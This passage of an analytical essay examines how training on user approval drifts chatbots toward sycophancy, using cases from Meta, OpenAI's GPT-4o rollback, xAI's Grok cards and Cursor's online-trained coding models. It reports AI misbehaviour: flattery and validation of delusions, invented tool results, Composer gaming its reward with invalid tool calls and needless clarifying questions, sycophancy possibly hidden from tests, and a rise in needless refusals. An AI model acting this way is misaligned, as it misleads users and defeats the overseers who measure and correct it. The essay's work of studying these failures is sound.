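Correction could be slow, though. Needless refusals on internal prompts jumped from 17 percent in V4 to 29 percent in V5 and did not return to the earlier level until V10, 15 weeks later. Some declines never reversed. Scores on MBPP, a test of basic programming, fell from 70 percent in V8 to 56 percent in V14. The team noticed the drop, but programming matters little to a social chatbot.

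The loop corrected a problem only after someone noticed it, wrote a question for the annotators or collected new examples, and changed the training data. Nie and colleagues report no measure of sycophancy, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether or how it changed.

The reported measures would not have exposed growing sycophancy and could have made it look like improvement. The model scores better when it refuses less, preaches less, cooperates more and sounds more positive. Each is a reasonable goal, but a chatbot that agreed with everything its users said would do well on all four.

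A sycophancy check is practical in a fast product loop. At Ash, Zhu and colleagues score every candidate for sycophancy and safety violations in each cycle, and reject any that does worse on these checks, however much it improves retention. This can stop a sudden jump in sycophancy, but it may let through increases too small to detect in one cycle, which could accumulate as the narrow wins did before Meta's launch. Comparing each candidate with the first version as well as the current one would make this drift easier to see.

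Even if the series had included a sycophancy score, it would be a poor test of how user ratings affect models, because the main reward came from paid annotators. Users influenced the models less directly, through the live prompts, the ranking of fine-tuning examples and the A/B tests.

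## Choosing checkpoints by A/B test, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

An A/B test can favor a flattering model over a candid one if users like the flattery and keep returning for it. In April 2025, OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that had done best with test users. Three days after finishing the rollout, it began withdrawing that version because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The same update added thumbs ratings to the reward, so training and selection may both have contributed to this behavior.

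### What picking the best of five does

Suppose a team trains five candidate models with slightly different recipes, none of which uses ratings. The models will still differ somewhat in how much they flatter. The team tests all five on users and releases the one that scores best on a metric such as the share of users who return the next day.

Let *m* be a candidate's score on the metric and *f* its level of flattery, both measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. If the two have a correlation of ρ and follow bell curves, then

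*f* = ρ*m* + √(1 − ρ²) × *e*,

where *e* is the part of flattery that has nothing to do with the metric. Picking the highest *m* has no effect on *e*, so the winner's flattery is on average ρ times its score. The best of five draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, the winner is therefore 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the field.

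If the average candidate flatters in 10 percent of its answers and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, the winner of five will flatter in about 11.2 percent on average, though in about one contest in four it will be less flattering than the average candidate. Adding candidates strengthens the effect slowly, from 0.28 standard deviations with two candidates to 0.58 with five and 0.77 with ten. The correlation matters more than the number of candidates. If it were 0.1, the winner of five would be only 0.12 standard deviations more flattering than average.

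A noisy test weakens selection. If chance contributes as much to the scores as real differences do, a true correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.35, and the winner's excess flattery falls to 0.41 standard deviations.

### When repeated selection adds up

Whether a second selection adds to the first depends on how the team makes its next candidates. Let *F*ₖ be the average flattery of the *k*th winner, measured from the original average, and let *h* be the share of one winner's excess that the next batch inherits. Then

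*F*ₖ = *h* × *F*ₖ₋₁ + 0.58.

| Selections | Nothing inherited (*h* = 0) | Half inherited (*h* = 0.5) | All inherited (*h* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.02 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 1.13 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 5.81 |

With full inheritance, the model in the example would go from flattering in 10 percent of answers to almost 16 percent after five selections, rising by little more than a percentage point each time. With half inheritance, the total increase would level off at about 2.3 points.

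The value of *h* is high for a team that continues training the winning checkpoint. OpenAI redoes post-training for each update, so its *h* should be low for quirks that arose by chance in one training run and higher for quirks that come from a recipe the team reuses.

The calculation assumes that candidates keep varying as much as before and that users keep preferring the more flattering ones. However, the earlier experiments suggest that this preference eventually levels off or reverses.

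One update cycle can also include several selections, since OpenAI often tests minor adjustments separately before combining them. If five adjustments each raise the share of flattering answers by half a percentage point, testers are unlikely to notice a problem in any single test, but the combined model's share could rise by 2.5 percentage points.

### How OpenAI chose HH

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it over the following year, about one every ten weeks. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose the April 2025 update. The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

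By then, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, using recipes meant to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They picked the few with the best scores on intelligence and safety and tested those on some users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

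This closely resembles the worked example, with a handful of finalists, a user metric and no test for flattery. But neither OpenAI's account nor the Times investigation reports the other finalists' scores or whether they were also trained on thumbs ratings, so it is impossible to tell how much of HH's flattery came from selection.

HH did worse in the conversations with staff that OpenAI calls a "vibe check." Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that some testers felt the model was slightly off but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company released HH despite the testers' doubts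 because users had responded well.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI's leaders receive emails from users who describe extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT |
| Late March | OpenAI releases GG, the version before HH |
| Thursday, April 24 | The rollout of HH begins |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout finishes |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and changes ChatGPT's instructions that night |
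| Monday, April 28 | The return to GG begins and takes about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

The A/B test may have judged the average user correctly despite the public complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the most vocal users hated HH, but a model can score well on average even if a large minority dislike it. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users, so even rare absurd answers would have reached many people. In one widely mocked example, the chatbot wrote that a café serving soggy cereal had potential.

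Another possibility is that people enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A short test would miss such a change. OpenAI published no ratings from before and after the release that would distinguish these explanations.

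### What caused the flattery

OpenAI acknowledges that HH was noticeably more sycophantic, that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the company had no release test for sycophancy. How much this reward contributed to the sycophancy is much less certain, because the update also changed how the model used memory and included training on fresher data.

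In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift.

Reward changes that look safe separately can favor flattery when combined. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower than a candid one on the primary reward, but one point higher on each of two new rewards. If the developers move a tenth of the total weight from the primary reward to one new reward, the flattering answer still trails by 0.08 points (0.9 × −0.2 + 0.1). If they move a tenth to each new reward, it leads by 0.04 (0.8 × −0.2 + 0.2). Tests of each new reward alone would find that training still favored candor.

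Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation. OpenAI's teams reviewed what went into HH and found that the company had given too much weight to conversations users liked, they write. Checking this would require an ablation, a set of training runs that each leave out one change, and OpenAI has not published one.

Thumbs ratings may also have influenced versions before HH. In its first statement, OpenAI said it normally used signals such as these ratings to teach its models. In its detailed account, it called the April reward "additional," which leaves open whether earlier updates used ratings in some other way.

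Some of the behavior may have come from the system prompt rather than from training. The system prompt is a set of instructions that starts every ChatGPT conversation and that users don't normally see. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as writing that the update first launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects on behavior.

Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback. The earlier prompt instructed the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and the later one instructed it to avoid sycophantic flattery. If the extracted text is genuine, OpenAI had directly asked for some of the behavior that people complained about. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes,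 so a behavior change caused by the prompt gives no evidence of how many training cycles a shift requires.

OpenAI had also seen cases in which the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

### Whether the shift began before April

After the rollback, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those updates included GG, the March version that OpenAI had just restored. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose its improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

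The shift may therefore have spanned at least two updates released about a month apart. The emails to OpenAI's leaders arrived in March, and GG came out only late that month. If some of the emails arrived before GG, an earlier version may have behaved similarly. The reporters say that a series of updates in early 2025 increased usage and made the chatbot act more like a friend.

A sycophancy score for each of the five updates would show whether flattery rose gradually or jumped with HH. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's detailed account gives no scores for the earlier versions, but the company could still run its current tests on the old checkpoints if it has kept them.

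The GPT-4o case therefore fits either a shift within one cycle or a slower drift that people noticed only when it became extreme. It does show that one update can make a model visibly more sycophantic when the company adds a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and makes several other changes at the same time.

### What OpenAI changed afterward

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to staff impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

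In its first statement, OpenAI also said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." That could help if people tire of flattery, but much depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Test users preferred HH's answers and also came back to it more often, so a measure based on whether users return daily would also have favored it.

The next major model, GPT-5, replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, about 14 weeks after the rollback. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy on conversations representative of real traffic and used the score as a reward during training. OpenAI then compared two GPT-5 models with the latest GPT-4o.

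| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 main | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Change in production, free users | – | −69% | – |
| Change in production, paid users | – | −75% | – |

The offline test used a fixed set of messages that could elicit sycophantic responses. For the production figures, OpenAI graded random samples of responses from early A/B tests. The offline score fell by 64 percent for the main model, so the two methods gave roughly similar results. But OpenAI gives only the relative change in production, so a 69 percent reduction could mean a fall from 10 percent of responses to 3 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.3 percent.

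On prompts representative of ChatGPT's traffic, GPT-5's main model also produced 44 percent fewer responses with a major factual error than GPT-4o did. Since much else had changed between the models, this doesn't show that reducing sycophancy caused the improvement.

Training against a sycophancy score may teach a model to hide its sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that a company might teach a model to avoid sycophancy only when it would be obvious. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, makes a similar objection, though it also calls the move from blatant to subtler flattery a large improvement for now. Testing for hidden sycophancy would require a measure not used in training, such as how often users later find that the model's advice was wrong.

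The commercial pressure to please users continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly." People who dislike warmth can avoid it, but those who choose a friendly personality may be the ones who most reward agreement.

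### What OpenAI's later tests measure

OpenAI's next tests focused on more specific harms. In October 2025, OpenAI updated the default GPT-5 model after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and reported 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. GPT-5.1 followed in November, and the commentary *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* notes that OpenAI reported worse results for that model on mental health and emotional reliance.

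These categories overlap with sycophancy but don't cover all of it. "Emotional reliance" covers responses that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot, and "mental health" covers those that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Neither would include praise for a mediocre business plan, for example.

OpenAI has also developed a way to estimate how often a model will misbehave before releasing it. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response, has the new model write a replacement, and grades the result. Two researchers from the simulated-user experiments, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, worked on the method. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it on about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, but not sycophancy.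 Three of them are close to the approval-favoring tendency:

| Incidents per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The forecast nearly matched the rise in invented tool results, which more than tripled. But it predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, which rose to two and a half times its earlier rate. This may be because the method replaces only one response in a conversation that an older model has shaped, so it would miss part of any dependence that builds up over many turns. However, the researchers found that their largest errors came mainly from differences between the test software and the real product, and preliminary experiments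 with several turns did not improve the forecasts.

These increases show that a behavior related to approval can rise sharply from one release to another without the pre-release estimate predicting it. The researchers compare whole models rather than training methods, so we can't tell from their results whether user ratings were responsible.

The same method could measure sycophancy. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method could be applied to any property of a deployed model, though not to behavior rarer than about one message in 200,000. OpenAI could have replayed the same conversations with HH and GG to compare them without exposing any user to HH.

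In August 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with versions of GPT-5.6. The system card, *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), has no section on sycophancy, but it reports tests in which simulated users pressured the model over long conversations. The larger model, Sol, broke the rules on emotional reliance in 3.9 percent of its messages, compared with 1.1 percent for the previous default. OpenAI nevertheless considers the two models comparable on this test, and saw no increase in such responses during experiments with real users. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so neither percentage is an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

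OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next-generation model improved on a related measure, handling emotional reliance better than Sol in tests of conversations with users under 18. OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change over time, so scores from different cards generally can't be combined into one series.

### How OpenAI uses feedback now

OpenAI continues to learn from users in several ways. GPT-5, for example, launched with a router that chose which model should answer each message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on how often users preferred a response, when they switched models, and whether answers were correct. A router like this can make the product more flattering without changing any model's weights, by sending more messages to a more agreeable model. Rewarding correctness counteracts this for questions with a checkable answer, but does less for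 personal advice.

OpenAI also uses feedback to find mistakes. One of its tests for GPT-5.6 consists of conversations that users had flagged as factually wrong. On these, Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors than the previous default model, and the smaller Luna made roughly 30 percent fewer. The company can learn much more about accuracy from a complaint about a specific error than from a thumbs-up, if someone checks the complaint.

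OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners before release, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). It still tests candidate models on live users, but now grades samples of the models' responses for harmful behavior instead of relying only on user preferences and usage.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI removed the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings after April 2025, gave it less weight, or kept it and added a penalty for sycophancy. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists information that users provide or generate among its training data but doesn't say how it uses their ratings.

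### A similar rise at xAI

xAI measured sycophancy before releasing Grok 4.1 in November 2025, and released the model even though it had become more sycophantic. In the two-week trial on live traffic described earlier, users chose Grok 4.1 over the previous version in 64.78 percent of comparisons, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. The results in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) allow a comparison over three models:

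| Measure (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields to a user's wrong suggestion | 7% | 19% / 23% | 4% / 3% |
| Answer differs with the user's stated belief | 36% | – | 35% / 38% |
| Validates a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Lies under pressure | 43% | 49% / 46% | 27% |

Where there are two figures, Grok 4.1's are with and without reasoning before the answer, and Grok 4.20's are for one agent and for several working together. The Grok 4.20 card uses a modified version of the lying test, so the row for that test is less comparable than the first row.

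In one release, the model became roughly three times as likely to yield to wrong suggestions. The Decoder suggests that xAI's effort to make the model more emotionally intelligent was responsible. This is plausible given what happened when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm, but xAI published no ablation either. xAI used other AI models to reward style and also lists human feedback among its training methods, but it doesn't say whether that feedback included users' ratings. The trial does show that users can prefer a model that is measurably more sycophantic than its predecessor, so the comparison alone would not have stopped the release.

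The increase was reversed less than five months later, when Grok 4.20 yielded less often than Grok 4 had. During training, xAI had another language model judge how severe the misbehavior in each response was, and lowered the reward accordingly. The company credits improvements in this training for the model correcting delusions more readily.

In one sycophancy test, xAI adds opposite beliefs to two copies of a real question, such as what the model thinks of UFO sightings, and counts how often the answers differ substantially. The rate was 36 percent for Grok 4 and barely changed for Grok 4.20. Some of these differences may be harmless, because a good answer can address what the user believes. But the result also fits Adler's concern that training removes obvious sycophancy more easily than subtle forms.

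Later scores are even lower. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a sycophancy rate of 0.04 percent, compared with 0.01 percent for Grok 4.5. xAI used an internal test in which a user confidently gives a wrong answer, and it doesn't establish that the results are comparable with those in earlier cards. A test that models almost never fail can still detect a large rise in sycophancy, but it will reveal little about a gradual shift in how they respond to opinions, plans and personal problems.

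## Whether daily and hourly updates speed the shift

OpenAI, xAI and Meta's character team released the models described so far weeks or months apart, while Cursor has retrained two of its coding products several times a day on users' behavior. If more frequent updates speed the shift toward seeking approval, these products are a good place to look for the effect, although programmers mostly want working code and give a coding tool fewer chances to flatter them.

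### What "online" can mean

In online training, feedback on a model's new responses can come from a fixed reward model, people who label each batch, or users' behavior in the live product.

Meta's round of training on hearts used a fixed reward model. Training of this kind can run for hundreds of quick steps without any new human judgment reaching the model. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks says one step of simulated training for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes 5 to 15 minutes.

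A fixed reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent improvement came from errors specific to its half of the data.

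The Anthropic team responded by collecting fresh labels. Roughly once a week, they trained new reward models and policies, then had crowd-workers chat with the newest policies and pick the better of two responses at each turn. Crowd-workers rated the resulting models significantly higher. The team also ran a comparison with the amount of data held fixed, to check that the improvement didn't come simply from having more data. Weekly retraining on human judgments is several years old. Meta's character team later did something similar about once a month.

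Cursor uses live behavior directly as the reward. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation that uses a simple signal. The code editor reports a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if the programmer types something else or ten seconds pass. A good suggestion is therefore recorded as rejected if the programmer takes more than ten seconds to read it.

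Some systems fall in between. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to suggest searches on the shopping site Taobao. Part of the reward comes from the model that predicts clicks in the live product.

The schedules differ by a factor of about a thousand:

| System | Source of the verdict | Time per cycle | Cycles in ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024–25 | Several, including thumbs | About ten weeks | 1 |
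| Meta's characters | Mainly annotators | About a month | 2 or 3 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowd-workers | About a week | 10 |
| Composer | Live users | Five hours at the fastest | Up to 336 |
| Cursor Tab | Live users | 1.5 to 2 hours | 840 to 1,120 |

### Tab, updated every two hours

Cursor's Tab model runs each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. It showed too many suggestions that programmers didn't want. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, had addressed the same problem in 2022 by adding a small separate model that hid suggestions scoring below 15 percent. Jain describes how Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold unwanted suggestions.

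Under the simplified reward described earlier, showing no suggestion gives a reward of zero, and showing one has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. In general, if an accepted suggestion adds *A* to the reward and a rejected one subtracts *B*, the threshold is *B*/(*A* + *B*), so raising the penalty for a rejection from 0.25 to 0.75 would move the threshold to 50 percent. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code.

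Training uses a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇*J* = average of *R* × ∇log π(*a*|*s*).

Here *J* is the average reward, *s* is the state of the programmer's code, *a* is what Tab did, and *R* is the resulting reward. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. When the programmer accepts a suggestion, the weights change so that Tab is more likely to make it again in the same situation, and a rejection makes Tab less likely to do so.

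Each training step has to average over actions taken by the current model. Once a step changes the model, the logged suggestions come from the previous version, so Cursor releases the new checkpoint, collects users' reactions to it and computes the next step from them. This cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than the one it replaced, and programmers accept them at a 28 percent higher rate. Jain doesn't describe this as an A/B test or give the number of steps. If programmers typed about as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all the gain came from withholding suggestions they would have rejected. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 30 percent, 100 suggestions with 70 rejections became 79 suggestions with about 49 rejections.

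Tab shifted toward what its users approve of, and in this case the shift was useful. GitHub uses a similar signal for its own edit suggestions, but more slowly. It trains dozens of candidate models a month, has staff try them, and tests the most promising on a small share of requests to see how often programmers accept or hide the suggestions.

### Composer, updated every five hours

Composer does longer work than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code on request, so its users react in more varied ways. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a cycle in which Cursor collects interactions with the current checkpoint, converts them into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs tests on the new checkpoint, including its own coding benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse.

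The team reports three A/B results for Composer 1.5, tested in the setting where Cursor chooses the model. Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and responses arrived 10.3 percent faster. The post gives neither margins of error nor the number of checkpoints behind these gains, so we can't calculate a rate of change per cycle.

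These measures track usefulness more closely than a heart or a thumbs-up does, but complaints could fall either because an agent writes better code or because it describes bad code more convincingly. The second effect could disappear once the programmer runs the code.

Composer also learned two ways to score well without being useful. One involved tool calls, the commands with which the agent reads a file or runs a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure earns −1. On a task with a 20 percent chance of success, a valid attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call is discarded and so earns 0. As training made failed attempts less likely, invalid calls became more likely. In effect, Cursor had accidentally given Composer a way to score zero, as it had deliberately done for Tab. It fixed the problem by counting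 invalid calls as failures.

The other concerned clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it began asking questions to avoid risky edits that could lower its score. Some questions are useful when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing drops steeply if nobody intervenes. They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

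At Meta, reactions had the opposite bias because users gave the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than the question that led to it. The direction of a shift depends on what the reward counts, while the update schedule affects how soon it happens.

### Why fresh data helps

To test the effect of prompt freshness, Nie and colleagues on Meta's character team trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6 percent higher engagement depth and 1.6 percent higher engagement breadth.

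This is good evidence that training on old conversations slows learning, and the gain in depth is larger than most of Meta's full releases achieved. But the models compared were generations about a month apart, so the comparison can't show whether a difference of hours matters. It also measured how much people chatted, and if flattery keeps people chatting, fresher prompts would help a model learn to flatter sooner too.

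Xiong, Dong and colleagues' work on iterative preference learning gives a theoretical reason for the result. A fixed set of comparisons covers only some of the responses a model could write. A reward model trained on those comparisons has to extrapolate to the rest, and training moves the policy toward responses whose scores are partly extrapolated. Having people compare the new policy's responses provides the missing data. By this argument, the need for new comparisons depends on how far the policy has moved since the last ones, which may have little to do with how many hours have passed.

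The gap can open quickly. Meta's September 2024 reward model, described earlier, picked the preferred response only 50.3 percent of the time, no better than chance, on October conversations in which annotators chatted with the characters themselves.

Developers can correct for stale responses to some extent by giving each logged response a weight,

*w* = π_new(*a*|*x*)/π_old(*a*|*x*),

so that responses the new model would give more often count for more. The correction makes the data noisier. A standard approximation is that 1,000 old responses are worth 1,000 divided by the average of *w*² in fresh ones. Take the flattering chatbot from earlier, whose share of flattering answers rose from 10 to 15.5 percent in one round. The old data would be worth about 970 fresh responses, so almost nothing is lost. If the share had jumped to 50 percent, it would be worth only about 360.

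Real responses contain many words, and the ratio for the whole response is the product of the ratios for each word, so staleness does more harm than this two-option example suggests. However, the research firm SemiAnalysis reports that learning tolerates moderately stale samples and suffers only when they are too old. It describes asynchronous training, in which the weights change while responses are still being written, as essential at scale. Hourly collection is therefore most valuable to a company whose model changes a lot in a few hours.

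### What fresh labels correct and what they reinforce

As in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, new judgments can correct a reward model's errors if raters notice them. If a model starts writing long lists that people dislike, an update five hours later limits how long they have to put up with the lists.

Frequent updates don't correct a bias that the raters share, because the new ratings agree with the old ones. For Anthropic's weekly data, Bai and colleagues instructed crowd-workers on the helpfulness task to choose the more helpful and honest response. Sharma, Tong and colleagues later analyzed helpfulness comparisons from this project and found that matching the user's beliefs was still among the strongest predictors of which response won. Asking similar people again the next week would have confirmed the preference. The Anthropic team had not focused on honesty, and wrote that techniques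 other than pure human feedback might train it better.

Fresh labels can still keep a shift from going too far, since people may tire of flattery. In the earlier example with a moving reference, the share of flattering answers rose from 10 percent to 15.5, 23, 33 and 45. Suppose users prefer flattery only until it makes up 25 percent of answers. If the company collects new ratings each round, the rise ends at 33 percent, because ratings of that version no longer favor flattery. If it keeps reusing the first round's ratings, the share rises to 45 percent and beyond. With smaller, more frequent rounds of fresh ratings, the rise would end closer to 25 percent.

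Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for keeping Composer's data fresh. They write that training on older data would be more likely to push a behavior past the point where it still improves the objective.

A model updated frequently could become flattering sooner but end up less flattering than one whose less frequent updates overshoot the level users like best. The frequently updated model would settle near that level, which may be well above what is compatible with sound advice.

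### More cycles, and how much each one changes

Updating the model more often doesn't by itself make it change faster. As described earlier, 30 daily rounds produce the same policy as one monthly round if their KL penalty is 30 times as strong. If the daily rounds keep the monthly penalty, the model changes as much in a month as it would in two and a half years of monthly rounds. Both results assume that each round uses the latest model as its reference and that the reward gap stays constant.

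Neither of Cursor's accounts shows where its products fall between these cases, and frequent updates are not necessarily small. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that each five-hour update requires "very large steps," though Cassano may have meant the amount of data behind each step, since the published account of Composer also stresses large batches.

Cursor collects new data for every step of Tab's training, which allows a rougher comparison. At 12 to 16 steps a day, Tab would need about two years to match Meta's single round of training on hearts, but only five or six days to match the first five iterations of the simulated therapy chatbot. A model can therefore shift within a week on this schedule if nearly every rating favors the same behavior, as in the simulation.

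Noise is a greater obstacle for a chatbot than for Tab. A service with a million messages a day, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on 0.6 percent of them, collects 250 ratings an hour. If half the ratings are for flattering answers and half for candid ones, and about half of all ratings are positive, chance alone typically produces a difference of 6 percentage points between the two groups. This difference is as large as the biggest effect of any single feature in the crowd-worker data, so an hourly update would mostly follow chance. Tab gets more than 16 million requests an hour, though it doesn't show a suggestion for all of them.

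Live data is also noisier per example. In simulation, Dzhulgakov explains, developers let the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. A real user's request produces only one attempt, so when a programmer complains, developers can't compare attempts to tell whether the cause was the answer, an unusually hard task or a bad mood. This adds noise without favoring any particular behavior, as long as the task's difficulty and the programmer's mood don't depend on which answer the model gave.

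Over many updates, noise partly cancels while a consistent preference adds up. Suppose each cycle moves a model one unit toward flattery and about five units in a random direction. After 25 cycles, the consistent and random movements are equally large, and after 100 the consistent one is twice as large. At five hours a cycle, 100 cycles take three weeks. A single monthly update computed from the same data would average out the noise equally well, so frequent updates have no advantage in this respect. With frequent updates, however, the drift would be hard to see in any one checkpoint.

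Faster updates also let a company fix a problem sooner once somebody notices it. Cursor can change the reward and deploy a corrected checkpoint the same day, while Meta took 41 days to replace V12. But fast cycles leave less time for checks that depend on people. OpenAI decided to withdraw HH about three days after its rollout began, and Composer could go through 14 cycles in that time. A week-long A/B test can't fit between checkpoints five hours apart, nor can the extended conversations in which OpenAI's staff first had doubts about HH. A company could still run slower checks alongside the loop, for instance on one checkpoint a week, and go back to an earlier version if that checkpoint fails.

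A very fast loop also favors quick reactions. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Evidence that takes longer to appear arrives after the model has been updated, and may never enter the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users responding less often but judging a finished result. Cassano therefore expects Cursor to lengthen the cycle again, after first shortening it to find good training settings.

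### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Cursor's developers accept that a live product gives a model more ways to cheat, but they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object. The developers can then treat each attempted hack as a bug report and use it to improve training. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

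The argument depends on that condition, and Composer's two hacks occurred because the reward did not meet it. Composer's needless questions presumably annoyed programmers, but their annoyance did not lower the score enough to stop the behavior. The developers found it by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Similarly, HH did well on OpenAI's user metrics while people complained about it in public. In both cases, people exposed the problem through evidence that was not part of the reward.

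Programming is still a favorable case because tests, colleagues and the programmer's own use of the program can reveal code that doesn't run. An edit that survives has usually passed some of these checks. The checks are incomplete, since a security flaw may stay hidden for months and some programmers keep code they haven't read, but they connect the reward to the quality of the work.

Praise in a conversation often has no such connection. Someone who is told that a mediocre business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up at once and learn otherwise a year later, or never. Nobody will go back to change the rating. The Claude data described above fits this account, since approval was low when users regretted acting on advice but not when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Updating a companion chatbot every hour would collect more of these early positive ratings without capturing any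 later regret.

Coding agents have this problem too. In AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor describes tests of when an agent should question a request and when it should trust a user who has explicitly confirmed a decision, and notes that users want different balances between the two. An agent that goes along with a poor design can write code that works and that the programmer keeps, so we couldn't tell from the share of surviving edits that it should have objected.

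### Sycophancy scores from live loops

Cursor's posts on Tab and Composer report acceptance, surviving edits, complaints and speed, but no sycophancy score. A model could improve on all four measures while becoming more or less willing to contradict its users. The closest measurement of behavioral drift is the fall in Composer's editing rate. Jackson and colleagues plot this fall over time but don't state in the text how many checkpoints it took.

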